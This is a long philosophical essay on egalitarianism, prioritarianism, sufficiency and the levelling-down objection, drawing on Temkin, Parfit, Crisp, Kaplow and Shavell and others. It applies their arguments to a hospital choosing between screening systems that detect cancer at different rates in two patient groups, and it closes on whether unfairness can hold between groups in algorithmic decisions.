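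The drawback of the deontic view is that it gives us no grounds to object to inequalities for which nobody is responsible. Parfit imagines a world whose two halves don't know of each other, with people in one half at a well-being level of 100 and people in the other at 200. If we think a world with everyone at 140 would be better, and our reason is the inequality, we must hold the telic view. The drawback matters little for the hospital, because it is responsible for its choice of screening system.

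### Testing the Slogan

Temkin thinks the strong claim gets most of its force from a principle he calls the Slogan. According to the Slogan, a situation can be worse than another in some respect only if it is worse for somebody in some respect, and the same goes for better. A pluralist could accept a milder principle, about which situation is worse overall, and still say that equality counts for something.

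If the Slogan is true, "Raise A only" isn't worse in any respect, because it isn't worse for anybody in any respect. So if being less fair is a way of being worse, the change doesn't make the system less fair. Somebody could still call a wider gap "less fair" while denying that it makes the system worse, but then it is hard to see why the hospital should care.

Temkin thinks many familiar arguments rely on the Slogan. Economists often think it irrational to reject a change that benefits some people and harms nobody. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined basketball fans who each choose to pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain play, and asked how anyone else could complain about the fortune Chamberlain makes, since they still have their own shares. The example persuades us partly because we assume Chamberlain's wealth doesn't make other people worse off. Temkin thinks we would feel less sure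 if it pushed up the price of housing, food and medical care.

Temkin's first counterexample adapts Parfit's non-identity problem. Suppose a generation can have children now and use up natural resources, or wait a few years and conserve them. If they have children now, they will live better themselves, but their children will live less well than they do. If they wait, they will live slightly less well, and their children will live as well as they do. Most people think it would be better to wait. But children conceived later would be different people. Waiting would not have been better for the children born now, because they would never have existed, and we don't harm people by failing to conceive them. So having children now is worse for nobody, and according to the Slogan it can't be worse in any respect.

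A defender could limit the Slogan to choices that don't affect who exists. Nils Holtug, a philosopher who has defended the Slogan against Temkin, argues that a plausible modification lets it handle the non-identity problem. One way to modify it is to allow that people can benefit from coming into existence. Waiting would then be better for the children born later, so the Slogan would no longer rule out preferring it. The hospital has the same patients whichever system it chooses, so even a limited Slogan would cover Raise A only. The non-identity problem makes the Slogan seem somewhat less obvious, but it does little to help group B's case.

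Temkin's other main counterexample has the same structure as the hospital's choice. He imagines an afterlife in which saints and sinners each fare as well as they deserve. The sinners' lives then improve until they are better off than the saints, whose lives stay the same. Nobody is worse off, yet most people think it is in some way bad that mass murderers fare better than saints. Temkin explains this by a principle of proportional justice, which holds that people should fare well in proportion to how well they have behaved. Readers who doubt that anyone deserves to suffer can still accept a milder version of the example, which requires only the belief that people shouldn't benefit from their crimes.

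Broome, who thinks that unfairness is always bad for the person who suffers it, replies that the change is bad for the saints. They deserve to do better than the sinners, so they suffer an injustice when they do worse. Temkin doubts this, because the saints might know nothing about the sinners, or might even be glad for them. He also describes a world of only sinners, who fare even better than saints would deserve to. If this is unjust, the injustice can hardly be bad for the sinners. Broome answers that this world contains no injustice, because desert concerns only how people should fare relative to each other. Temkin disagrees because he thinks it is unjust to punish an innocent person, or to punish a guilty one too harshly, however we treat everyone else.

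Even if Broome is right, his reply doesn't help the objector, because an egalitarian can then say that inequality always harms somebody too. Temkin finds a similar difficulty when he asks which theories of a good life would support the Slogan.

- On one theory, only conscious experiences are good or bad for people. The objector can then say that B's patients have lost nothing if they feel no different. But if the Slogan is also true, freedom, justice and rights have no value except through how they make people feel, and few people accept this.
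- On another theory, it is good for people to get what they most deeply want. Some people care deeply about living in an equal society, so a wider gap is bad for them.
- On a third, some things are good for people whatever they feel or want. The objector would have to show that equality isn't one of these things, and the Slogan can't show that.

Holtug thinks that this part of Temkin's argument is far from conclusive. Temkin does show that an objector can't settle the matter just by asking "who is worse off?" But his saints and sinners example suggests only that something can be bad without being bad for anybody, not that inequality is bad in this way.

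### Keeping the objection

In *Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan*, Marc Ramsay (2005) defends the Slogan against Temkin's argument that it would rule out many other values along with equality. Ramsay argues that we can explain freedom, rights, autonomy and virtue by how they affect people for better or worse, but can't do this for equality of outcome. He also notes that the Slogan leaves open how much weight to give to different people's gains and losses. Somebody who cares about desert could give less weight to a sinner's gain, just as the priority view gives less weight to a gain for someone already well off.

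This flexibility partly answers Temkin's example. If a sinner's gain counts for nothing, the afterlife in which sinners overtake saints is no better than the one before. But Temkin thinks it is worse, and under the Slogan it cannot be worse if nobody is worse off. In the hospital's case, an objector following Ramsay could value a gain for group A less than an equal gain for group B, but could never count A's gain as a loss.

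Temkin says he doesn't understand people who reject the Slogan and still find the levelling-down objection crushing. In *Reconsidering the Levelling-down Objection against Egalitarianism*, Doran (2001) tries to explain their view. He assumes the Slogan is false, so that some things matter even though they aren't good or bad for anyone. But he thinks such things matter only if their value comes from how people wilfully behave, including what they intentionally think. He calls this the Principle of Person-Relevance.

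Many values pass Doran's test. What people deserve depends on how they have chosen to live, virtue consists in certain kinds of wilful behaviour, and a promise creates a duty because somebody chose to make it. Equality fails the test because an egalitarian objects to one person having less than another, whatever either has done. On Doran's view, being born blind is undeserved, but that alone doesn't make it objectionable. Another philosopher, Dennis McKerlie, argues that the worse-off have a moral claim to an equal share. Doran replies that McKerlie doesn't explain where this claim comes from, whereas we can explain the claim to a kept promise.

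Doran's principle fits our judgements about saints and promises, and it explains why levelling down can seem pointless to someone who accepts those judgements. An egalitarian will still ask why bad luck shouldn't also matter in itself, and a principle chosen partly because it excludes luck can't settle that. Doran concedes that his principle may have less immediate appeal than the Slogan. It also works better against complaints about natural inequalities than against complaints about those that institutions create. Suppose the hospital has undertaken to serve all its patients equally well. The claim of patients in B would then rest on something people wilfully did, and Doran's principle would give no reason to ignore it.

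### How much weight inequality can carry

A pluralist who rejects the strong claim and accepts the weak one still has to say how much inequality matters. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Levelling-Down Objection and the additive measure of the badness of inequality*, argues that on one natural measure of inequality, the pluralist must give inequality almost no weight.

The measure, which Temkin favours, takes every pair of people and adds up the differences in their well-being, leaving out any that are the worse-off person's own fault. The reasoning is that if it is bad for one person to be worse off than another, it must be worse for two people to be. Suppose one person in a population of *n* is at level 2 and everyone else is at level 1. There are *n* − 1 unequal pairs with a difference of 1 each, so the total badness is *n* − 1. If the best-off person falls to level 1, the badness falls to zero,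 and the only loss is one unit of well-being for one person.

To deny that this levelling down makes things better overall, an egalitarian must say that the one unit of well-being lost outweighs the *n* − 1 units of inequality removed. With 101 people, a unit of inequality must then count for less than a hundredth of a unit of well-being, and with a million and one people, less than a millionth. Since the population can be as large as we like, the weight of inequality must be zero or negligible.

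The same thing happens with raising up. Suppose that each group has 100 patients with cancer, and that the good the hospital distributes is each patient's chance of detection. "Raise A only" adds 0.15 to the chance of each patient in A, a total gain of 15. But each patient in A is now further ahead of every patient in B, and there are 10,000 such pairs, so total inequality rises by 1,500. "Raise A only" is then better overall only if inequality has less than a hundredth of the weight of the gain. With 10,000 patients in each group, the limit is a ten-thousandth, although each patient's chances are the same as in the smaller case.

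Gustafsson considers ways around the result. Capping how bad inequality can be doesn't help, because inequality would still have almost no weight in large populations. Counting equal pairs as good doesn't help either, because levelling down creates more of them. Taking an average instead of a total does work. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, divides the total of all the differences by the square of the population and by the average level. In Gustafsson's example it falls from about 0.17 with two people to less than 0.01 with 101. But averaging means giving up Temkin's simple idea that more pairs of unequal people means more that is bad. Rabinowicz (2003), in *The size of inequality and its badness*, draws a related distinction between the degree and the amount of inequality between pairs, and separates both from how bad the inequality is.

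A gap measure for two groups avoids the problem in the same way, because the difference between two detection rates doesn't grow when the hospital treats more patients. This is why the table of overall scores could use a weight as large as 0.5. Another response is to give up the weak claim and accept that levelling down sometimes makes things better overall, but that is much harder to believe about cancer patients than about fine wine.

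### A proof that fairness can hurt everyone

The law professors Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue more generally against giving weight to fairness. *The Conflict between Notions of Fairness and the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1999) defines a notion of fairness as a principle for judging legal rules that depends at least partly on something other than people's well-being, where well-being includes anything a person values. Corrective justice is an example, because it holds that wrongdoers should compensate their victims even if nobody's well-being depends on it. If a person's judgements depend only on well-being, we can write them as a function W = F(U₁, …, Uₙ), where each U is one individual's well-being. If fairness counts too, the function becomes Z = F(U₁, …, Uₙ, x), where x is a full description of the situation.

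They first consider situations in which everyone is in the same position. Suppose every driver is equally likely to cause an accident or to be the victim of one. Under a negligence rule, only drivers at fault pay, and each person's well-being is 100. Under strict liability, whoever causes the accident pays, and each person's well-being is 90. An analyst who thinks the negligence rule is fairer gives it 5 extra points. If that rule becomes more expensive to run and well-being under it falls to 88, the analyst still prefers it, by 93 to 90, although every driver would be better off under strict liability.

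*Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2000) explains a proof that doesn't require people to be in the same position.

1. If fairness has any weight, there must be two possible situations, Fair and Unfair, in which each person is exactly as well off, but we judge Fair to be better because it is fairer. For example, wrongdoers in Unfair might pay higher fines instead of compensating their victims, who get the same money from social insurance.
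2. Imagine a third situation, Unfair-II, which is the same as Unfair except that it saves a tiny amount in administrative costs, perhaps a penny per person.
3. If Fair was definitely better than Unfair, a penny can't be enough to reverse the verdict, so Fair is also better than Unfair-II.
4. But everyone is better off in Unfair-II than in Fair. We have therefore preferred a situation that is worse for every single person.

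This proof doesn't apply to a gap in well-being. If each person is as well off in one situation as in another, the gap is the same in both, so step 1 can't begin. Kaplow and Shavell explicitly exclude many concerns about the distribution of income from the notions they criticise. But ranking by the gap alone still breaks the Pareto condition if we treat detection rates as well-being, as the worked example showed. An overall judgement that gives the gap a moderate weight, like the one with a weight of 0.5, doesn't break it.

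Detection rates aren't well-being, so the proof may still apply to someone who cares about them for their own sake. Suppose the hospital could make up for B's lower detection rate with better treatment, leaving every patient as well off as under a system with equal rates. If we still prefer the system with equal rates because it is fairer, we can give each patient under the other system a penny and get the same result as before.

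The proof concerns what happens when fairness influences a decision. It doesn't show that the word "unfair" is misapplied, and Kaplow and Shavell accept that logic alone can't show that making everyone worse off is wrong. But many people care about fairness because they want to protect individuals, and it is awkward for them if their principle sometimes harms the people it was meant to protect.

### Rights that people can waive

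Kaplow and Shavell's proof assumes continuity and independence. Continuity means here that some gain in well-being is too small to outweigh a given amount of unfairness. Independence means that the ranking of two options doesn't depend on whether a third is available. The legal scholar Howard Chang accepts the proof but rejects these assumptions. *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (Chang 2000) treats fairness as a right that people can waive. We first find the fairest available option, using whatever notion of fairness we like, and everyone is entitled to it. If everyone prefers another option, they would all waive their right, so we rank that option higher. If somebody would lose by the change, we rank the fairest option higher.

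Chang's theory gives weight to fairness and never prefers an option that is worse for everyone. Kaplow and Shavell object that it lets a penny per person outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang answers that it does so only when everyone gains the penny and would agree to the exchange. In all other cases, fairness takes priority over well-being.

They are harsher about giving up independence, which they call "absurd". If X is morally better than Z, they argue, it can't become worse just because somebody discovers that Y is possible, if nobody is going to choose Y. Chang replies that whether people waive a right depends on what will happen if they don't. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a person has a right not to read a certain book, but would rather read it than let someone else do so. That person may agree to read it if the other person otherwise could, but has no reason to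 agree if the other person couldn't.

Chang is right that the Pareto principle alone doesn't force us to ignore fairness. But his theory makes fairness oddly easy to override, since even a great injustice stops mattering once each person gains a penny. A believer in fairness might prefer Kaplow and Shavell's conclusion and accept that fairness is occasionally worth making everyone slightly worse off.

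The exchange between them also concerns only changes that make every person better off. Raise both could be such a change, because patients in group B get a better chance of detection in return for waiving any complaint about the gap. Under Raise A only, they get nothing in return, so they have no reason to waive it. Someone who holds a theory like Chang's could therefore accept Raise both and still say that Raise A only is unfair to group B. To deny that, an opponent needs the stronger principle that a change can't be unfair to people it leaves as well off as before, which the saints and sinners example puts in doubt.

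## Middle views: priority, sufficiency and conditional equality

Someone who dislikes Raise A only may be worried about the patients in group B rather than the gap itself. The system still misses four in ten of their cancers, and the person may feel that the hospital has improved the wrong thing. Several philosophers have tried to capture this concern for people who are doing badly without treating every wider gap as a loss.

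### Priority to the worse off

The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined having two children, one healthy and one with a serious health condition. The healthy child would do better in a suburb, but the other needs treatment that only the city offers. In a 1991 lecture, Parfit put numbers on how well off each child would be. In the city the healthy child would be at 20 and the other at 10, and in the suburb they would be at 25 and 9. The suburb has the higher total, but Nagel thought it more urgent to help the second child, and he called moving to the city an egalitarian decision. Parfit pointed out that we can choose the city without valuing equality, if we think that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. He named this the priority view, and philosophers now call its supporters prioritarians. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025)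 credits his lecture with starting the modern debate.

The view is easy to write as a formula. If w₁ to wₙ are the well-being levels of n people, the score of an outcome is

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ),

where g is a function that always rises (it is strictly increasing) but rises more and more slowly (it is strictly concave). Because g always rises, any gain to anybody improves the score, however well off they already are. Because it flattens out, a gain to somebody near the top improves the score less than an equal gain to somebody lower down.

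In the hospital example, we can treat each group's detection rate as its level and use the square root for g. Under Raise A only, group A goes from 80 to 95, which adds 0.80 to the score. The same fifteen points for group B, from 60 to 75, would add 0.91. So raising the better-off group always counts as an improvement, but a smaller one than an equal gain for the group behind. Here, thirteen points for B add about as much as fifteen for A. With a function that flattens faster, such as minus one divided by the level, eight points for B would match A's fifteen. Parfit doesn't say how much priority is right, and thinks we have to use our judgement.

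Parfit compares being badly off to living at a high altitude. People up there find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. In the same way, a prioritarian wants to help group B because 60% is low, not because it is lower than 80%.

Separability, the formal version of this idea, requires that the ranking of two outcomes not depend on how well off the unaffected people are. Raising A only doesn't affect group B, so for prioritarians A's gain is worth the same whether B is at 60, 10 or 95.

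Parfit's best-known argument for separability is that research on ancient Egypt can't be relevant to whether we should have children now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example. Suppose a policy would raise Able from 50 to 54 and lower Baker from 100 to 90, and that we score outcomes by adding three times the lowest level, twice the middle one and once the highest. A third person, Rick, lives far away and is unaffected. If Rick is at 70, the policy raises the score from 390 to 392, but if he is at 10, it lowers the score from 230 to 228. It seems odd that we should need to know Rick's level to decide what to do for Able and Baker.

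This is convincing for people on another planet but less so for two groups of patients in one hospital, because the hospital is responsible for both groups and chose the system that serves them differently. A critic could accept separability for strangers and reject it for people the same institution serves.

The priority view also seems to avoid the levelling-down objection. *Prioritarianism* (2014) explains that, on this view, we can improve a situation only by improving someone's condition. A prioritarian can therefore say that Cut A is worse than Start and in no way better.

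Still, we can't always tell a prioritarian from an egalitarian by their choices. The decomposition theorem shows that we can rewrite any prioritarian score as total well-being minus some measure of inequality, without changing the ranking. With the square root, for example, the measure of inequality rises from about 0.7 at Start to 2.0 under Raise A only, while the total rises from 140 to 155. An egalitarian who uses this measure will say that the change increases inequality, but that the gain in well-being outweighs this. A prioritarian will say that the change is good, and would have been better if the gain had gone to B. They agree that the hospital should accept the change, but disagree about whether anything about it is unfair.

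### What prioritarians leave out

In *Equality, priority or what?*, Temkin (2003) finds the priority view plausible in its own right, but not as an account of equality or a substitute for egalitarianism. It permits vast increases in inequality for the sake of a slight gain to the worse-off. It also approves of vast gains to the very best-off, as long as these don't come at the expense of people with more urgent needs. It can't explain why some people feel guilty about how they fare relative to others. A well-off prioritarian can regret that others are badly off and that nobody is doing enough about it, but the only thing they can regret about their own position is that it isn't even better.

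Temkin tests separability with a story about space travellers who can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet whose inhabitants would benefit from it. In one version the inhabitants are much better off than everyone else in the universe, and in the other they are much worse off. Their own level and the size of the benefit are the same in both. Temkin thinks the travellers should be willing to make a larger sacrifice when the inhabitants are worse off than everyone else. Prioritarians can reply that the benefit is equally valuable in both versions, but that in the first we regret that the asteroid can't go to a needier planet. That reply would also explain some of the unease about Raise A only, since we naturally wish that a better test for group A worked for group B.

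Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve object instead that prioritarians treat a choice within one life like a choice between two people. Suppose Anandi will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal probability, and needs treatment before anyone knows which. The treatment for the severe impairment would leave her at 4 if it turns out to be severe and at 7 if it turns out to be slight. The treatment for the slight impairment would leave her at 2 or 10 respectively. The second treatment is better for her on average, at 6 against 5.5. But if we take the square root of each level before averaging, the first treatment scores higher, at 2.32 against 2.29, so a prioritarian who ranks treatments this way would give Anandi the one that is worse for her in expectation.

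Now suppose Bernard will certainly develop the severe impairment and Chimwala the slight one, with the same numbers, and we can treat only one of them. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think it does matter here that Bernard is worse off than Chimwala, because the two have competing claims. The prioritarian formula gives the same answer in both cases, so it gives no weight to this competition. Some prioritarians respond by applying their view only to conflicts between people. Others apply the formula to each person's expected well-being instead of their well-being in each possible outcome.

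If Otsuka and Voorhoeve are right, it matters that B is worse off *than A* when the two compete for the same improvement. But this doesn't obviously help group B in the case of Raise A only, where A's gain takes nothing B could have had.

### Whether priority is good for anyone

Another objection, which Temkin takes from the philosopher Ingmar Persson, is that prioritarians can't consistently complain that equality is "good for nobody". Suppose the hospital can raise either group by fifteen points, but not both. A prioritarian thinks it better to help B, although patients gain the same amount in total either way. The extra value of helping B isn't a benefit to any patient. So prioritarians also believe in value that goes beyond what is good for people, and Temkin thinks they should therefore be less impressed by the complaint that equality has the same feature.

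I think Persson is right that a prioritarian can't reject equality simply for being an impersonal value, but the point is limited. Prioritarians use the impersonal part of their view only to compare the sizes of benefits, never to count something as an improvement when nobody benefits. They can say they object to the second use. But Weber notes in *Should Desert Replace Equality?* that Campbell Brown thinks even the priority view is open to the levelling-down objection.

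The legal scholar Matthew Adler tries to show that priority is about individuals after all. He gives each person a claim to whichever of two outcomes is better for them, and no claim if they are equally well off in both. The strength of a claim can depend on how much the person would gain and how badly off they are. When two claims conflict, the stronger one decides, but a claim with no other claim against it doesn't need to be weighed.

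Patients in A therefore have a claim to Raise A only over Start, and patients in B have no claim either way. For Temkin, people instead have complaints about how they fare relative to others within a single outcome, so B's complaint is stronger under Raise A only than at Start. Much of the dispute about raising up is over whether to compare a group's position across the two decisions, as Adler does, or with the other group's position, as Temkin does. Neither can use his own framework to show that the other is making the wrong comparison.

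### The worst-off group and nobody else

Giving B more and more priority eventually leads to maximin, which ranks decisions only by the outcome of the worst-off group. Group B is at 60 under Start, Raise A only and Cut A, so maximin ranks these three equally. It ranks Raise both first because B is at 65. Maximin alone therefore gives no reason to prefer Start to Cut A, although the system misses twenty more cancers per hundred under Cut A.

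Leximin repairs this with a tie-break. If the worst-off are equally well off under two decisions, it compares the second-worst-off, and so on. It ranks "Start" above "Cut A" because A's detection rate is 80% instead of 60%, and "Raise A only" above "Start" because A's rate is 95% instead of 80%. Leximin therefore satisfies the Pareto condition. But the tie-break applies only when B's rate is exactly the same under both decisions. If the new test lowered B's rate from 60% to 59.9%, leximin would rank "Raise A only" below "Start", however many more cancers the hospital found in A.

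The best-known principle of this kind is John Rawls's difference principle, which applies to a society's basic institutions, not to single decisions like the hospital's. It allows inequalities that benefit the worst-off. Temkin points out that Rawls is inconsistent about whether to allow gains to the better-off that benefit no one else. A "lexical" version of the principle, which works like leximin, allows some of them. But in several places Rawls seems to rule out any inequality that doesn't contribute to the long-term prospects of the least fortunate.

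On that stricter reading, Raise A only is objectionable because A's extra fifteen points do nothing for B. But A's existing twenty-point lead doesn't help B either, so if the hospital followed the rule and couldn't find a way to help B, it would have to adopt Cut A. The strict reading therefore accounts for the worry about raising up, but it also brings back levelling down.

Maximin and leximin also have an implausible consequence when the worst-off can gain only a little. Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, imagines one person at 8.9 and a thousand others at 9.1, all in serious pain. We can either give the first person a chocolate, which raises her to 9, or relieve the pain of the other thousand, which raises them to 100. Absolute priority favours the chocolate. Crisp thinks this "almost as absurd as leveling down". In the hospital, the same rule would favour (61, 61)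 over (95, 60), giving up thirty-four points in A to gain one in B.

### Having enough

If absolute priority is too strong, we might go back to weighing benefits. Crisp thinks this fails too. He imagines a welfare scale on which going from 1 to 2 is worth 100, from 2 to 3 is worth 99, and so on down to 3 for going from 98 to 99. We can relieve the pain of ten people and raise them from 1 to 51, or give fine chocolates to 15,000 people and raise them from 98 to 99. Relieving the pain is worth 37,750 and the chocolates are worth 45,000, so on this view we should hand out the chocolates. We could avoid this by making the number of people matter less the better off they are. But Crisp thinks it would then matter too little whether we gave a benefit to ten rich people or to ten thousand who were richer still.

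Crisp's solution is a version of the sufficiency view, which holds that what matters is whether each party has enough. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt applied this view to money in 1987, arguing that economic equality isn't important in itself. Temkin replies that most of Frankfurt's arguments attack a straw man, because egalitarians readily grant that money as such isn't what matters. Crisp avoids this reply by applying the sufficiency view to welfare.

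Crisp imagines an impartial and compassionate spectator who would care more about people the worse off they were, but only up to the level at which a life is sufficiently good. Below that threshold, Crisp's rule works like the priority view. Non-trivial benefits to people below it have absolute priority over benefits to people above it, and nobody above it has priority over anybody else. Some versions are less strict. Benbaji, in *Sufficiency or Priority?*, describes the basic idea of the sufficiency view as giving at least some priority to people below the threshold.

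For the hospital, everything depends on what counts as enough.

- If a detection rate of 50% is enough, both groups already have enough, and only the total matters. Raise A only is simply an improvement.
- If 80% is enough, A has enough at Start and B doesn't. A's extra fifteen points are still worth having, but any non-trivial gain for B would come before them, so (80, 65) would be better than (100, 60).
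- If 90% is enough, neither group has enough. A's gain from 80 to 90 then matters in the same way as gains to B, though less per point.

None of these thresholds makes the wider gap count against Raise A only. A supporter of the sufficiency view can say that the hospital is failing B and that A's gain doesn't change how badly.

It is hard to say where the threshold should be. Crisp rejects setting it at the point where people's needs are met, because in a society of very rich people and poor people whose needs are met, compassion would still favour some transfers to the poor. He also accepts that any threshold has sharp effects. If it is at 25, raising one person from 22 to 24 takes priority over raising any number of people from 26 to 100.

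Prioritarians doubt that there is such a threshold. Nils Holtug imagines a population in which half the people live for 300 years and half for 100, and even the shorter lives reach the threshold. A drug that gave everyone 200 years instead seems to make things better, although the total is the same and everyone already had enough. One response, proposed by Campbell Brown, is to keep the threshold but still give priority to the worse-off above it.

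### The argument about Beverly Hills

Crisp's Beverly Hills case is the main test of whether gaps matter among people who all have enough. It involves a choice between giving fine wine to ten rich people and giving it to 10,000 super-rich people. Crisp's main claim is that there is no reason to favour the rich just because they are worse off than the super-rich, even if the groups were the same size and the benefits equal.

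Temkin replies that an egalitarian could agree with Crisp about this case, because on some measures of inequality it makes no difference who gets the wine. One such measure adds up how far everybody is from the median person. In the real world both the rich and the super-rich are far above the median, so raising either by two points increases the total by the same amount. Temkin also thinks that fairness and compassion are separate concerns. Suppose John is miserable because of a choice he knew was foolish, or because a branch fell on him. A compassionate person would want to help him in both cases, but Temkin feels a much stronger pull to help in the second, where the misery is unfair.

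In *Egalitarianism and Compassion* (2003), Crisp objects that Temkin sets the example in the wrong world. The rich and the super-rich are supposed to be the only people who exist, and a god rains down cases of wine on one group or the other. Temkin's measures favour the rich in that world, which Crisp takes as a reason to doubt them. He says his disagreement with Temkin over John comes from desert, not fairness.

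In Temkin's story, he hides a $20 bill from Andrea so that Becky can find it. Crisp would hide it too, but because that would be kinder and Becky would enjoy it more. Crisp also changes the story so that Temkin can only let Andrea have the bill or kick it into a fast-flowing stream. On Temkin's view there is some reason to kick it into the stream, and Crisp can't accept that.

In this version, unlike the original, Becky gets nothing either way, so the only question is whether Andrea should have more. Most people probably share Crisp's reaction. But they may not be reacting to equality alone, since destroying money is wasteful and a father who did it would seem spiteful towards Andrea. The stakes are also so small that it is hard to tell whether we see no reason to kick the bill away or only a tiny one.

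Crisp also defends his account of how our sense of comparative fairness began, though he now traces it to resentment instead of envy. The sympathy he means is more primitive than the kind Temkin had in mind. In his story, a hunter-gatherer is angry when someone else finds berries and he doesn't. He then feels the same anger on behalf of his children, and eventually on behalf of strangers, and the anger goes away if the luckier person drops their berries into a pond. This could well be where the feeling comes from. But compassion presumably also began as an instinct, and Crisp doesn't think that discredits compassion.

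Temkin offers a more useful comparison by placing Andrea and Becky among millions of equally deserving people. In the first situation, the sisters are by far the best off. In the second, they are by far the worst off. In the third, Andrea is the best off of all and Becky the worst off. Each sister's life is excellent and is the same in all three. On Crisp's view, nobody has priority in any of them. On the priority view, Becky comes before Andrea, but it is equally good in all three that Becky finds the bill. On Temkin's view, it is better that Becky finds it when she is among the worst off. Readers who agree with Temkin have a reason to think relative position matters even when everyone has enough.

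The Beverly Hills case doesn't fully transfer to the hospital. Each person in Beverly Hills is doing well, but a group with a 95% detection rate is doing well only on average. The system still misses the cancers of five in every hundred people who have the disease, and those five don't have enough by any standard. So someone who thinks the gap between 99% and 95% is unimportant can't rely on Crisp's reason for ignoring the gap between the rich and the super-rich.

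### Equality with conditions attached

Andrew Mason has proposed conditional egalitarianism, the view that equality is valuable in itself, but only when at least some people benefit from it. Blinding the sighted benefits nobody, so the resulting equality has no value. The same is true of Cut A. But changing Start to (70, 70) is good in respect of equality, because B gains ten points.

This view also excuses raising up. Start is more equal than both Raise A only and Raise both, but nobody is better off at Start, so its greater equality has no value. A conditional egalitarian of this kind can't object to any change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Their commitment to equality affects only choices in which one group gains and another loses.

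Crisp defends a similar combination of ideas, though not as a form of egalitarianism. If Anya has had a miserable childhood and Bikhu a wonderful one, and we have one Disneyland holiday to give away, Crisp thinks we can take their relative positions into account and give it to Anya. But he adds, roughly, that a feature that makes someone worse off can't count in favour of an outcome unless someone else gains. He suspects that egalitarianism gets some of its appeal from being confused with this position. On this view, the hospital would have a reason to choose B if the same money could improve the test for either group, but B's position would give it no reason to refuse an improvement that only A can gain from.

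Egalitarians may seem to add the condition only to escape the objection. If inequality is bad because it is unfair, as Temkin thinks, it is hard to see why it should stop being unfair when no remedy would help anybody. B's patients are just as far behind A's when the hospital has no way to help them.

Defenders of equality can reply that many things have value only in the right setting. Praise, for example, is worth having only if it is sincere. Temkin mentions Shelly Kagan and Frances Kamm as arguing that the same property can matter in one context and not in another. In a world where everyone is blind, the blindness might cancel the value of equality, not just outweigh it. Temkin considers this position important but prefers to reject the objection directly.

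The reply shows that a value can be conditional, but it doesn't show that equality is such a value, or that benefit is the right condition. One could say instead that equality matters only among people who are already doing reasonably well. That would also explain why equal blindness is worthless, but it wouldn't excuse raising up, because the condition doesn't depend on who gains. This view is almost the opposite of the sufficiency view, on which gaps stop mattering once everyone has enough.

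Crisp has a similar difficulty with exceptions. He words his restriction so that it doesn't apply to people who deserve to be worse off. Temkin asks why it shouldn't also make an exception for comparative unfairness. Crisp answers that he worded it that way only so that people who believe in desert could accept it, and that they may eventually give up desert too. This answer is consistent, but it means abandoning the judgement that sinners shouldn't fare better than saints.

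Egalitarians can also go on adding conditions indefinitely to handle awkward cases. Weber discusses an example of Kagan's in which a sinner is worse off than a saint, but the sinner has more than he deserves and the saint has less. Kagan sees no reason to help the sinner first. An egalitarian could respond that equality counts only when the worse-off person is at least as deserving of help. Kagan then supposes that both fall equally far short of what they deserve, which meets the condition, and still finds the sinner's claim no stronger than the saint's.

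The condition that somebody must benefit also makes comparisons intransitive. A decision at (59, 62) is more equal than Start and better for B, so it is better than Start in respect of equality. Cut A, at (60, 60), is more equal than (59, 62) and better for A, so it is better than (59, 62) in the same respect. But Cut A isn't better than Start in this respect, because nobody gains. Whether equality counts in favour of a decision then depends on which alternative we compare it with, and a conditional egalitarian has to explain why that is acceptable.

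Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen try to avoid the objection without an added condition. Their common-good conception of equality, in *Inequality, injustice and levelling down*, treats a situation as more unjust the further it is from an ideal. The ideal is an equal division of the total in the available distribution with the highest average. Poverty for all is then far from the ideal even though it is equal. Their reasoning seems less ad hoc than Mason's condition. We care about equal shares of a good because the good matters to people, so equal shares of more of it are better than equal shares of less.

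Among the four decisions, Raise both has the highest average, 80, so the ideal is (80, 80). No available system achieves this, but it still serves as a standard. Cut A leaves both groups twenty points short of it, while Start leaves only B short. Christiano and Braynen also hold that a situation is less unjust than another if it is better for some people and worse for nobody. On their view, Raise A only is therefore less unjust than Start.

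That is harder to accept than their verdict on Cut A. If we added up each group's distance from 80 in either direction, Start would be 20 points from the ideal and Raise A would be 35. If we counted only shortfalls, the two would tie, because B is 20 points short in both. To get their result, Christiano and Braynen must treat A's rise from 80 to 95 as a reduction in injustice, although A already has its full equal share. We can agree that the rise is good for A's patients without agreeing that it makes the hospital more just.

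Their ideal does give group B a complaint that doesn't depend on A's actual gain. If Start and Cut A were the only possibilities, the ideal would be 70 for each group, and B would be ten points short. Once Raise both becomes possible, the ideal is 80 and B is twenty points short, even if the hospital changes nothing. B's complaint grows because the hospital could do better, and refusing to improve the test for group A would not answer it.

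## Whether unfairness can hold between groups

So far we have treated group B as if it were one person with one complaint. But most of the philosophers in this dispute write about individuals, such as Andrea with her one sweet, while a fairness measure compares averages over thousands of people. Someone could agree that Andrea has a complaint about Rebecca's second sweet and still doubt that one group can have a complaint about another group's detection rate.

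### Groups and their members

Philosophers usually state theories of distributive justice for individuals, as Hertweck, Heitz and Loi point out in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024). Rawls is a partial exception, because his difference principle compares the average prospects of social classes.

Group averages can be equal even when individuals fare very differently. Hertweck and colleagues imagine a bank clerk who decides every loan by tossing a coin. If the groups are large, about half of each group gets a loan, and so does about half of the people in each group who would repay it. Selection, detection and error rates are therefore about equal across groups, but of two equally deserving applicants, one may get a loan and the other may be refused.

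Averages can also point to the wrong group. Suppose people need a level of 50 to have enough. In one group, 95 people are at 51 and five are at 1, so the average is 48.5. In another, 95 people are at 49 and five are at 99, so the average is 51.5. Judged by the averages, the second group has enough and the first does not, although only five people in the second group have enough.

A gap between groups can also exist without wronging anyone. Thomsen's *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm* describes a hospital whose software tells malignant tumours from benign ones. Half of the tumours in the majority group are malignant, compared with 20% in the minority group. If the software is always right, the groups' selection rates (the share of patients diagnosed with cancer) differ by 30 percentage points, even though every patient gets the correct diagnosis.

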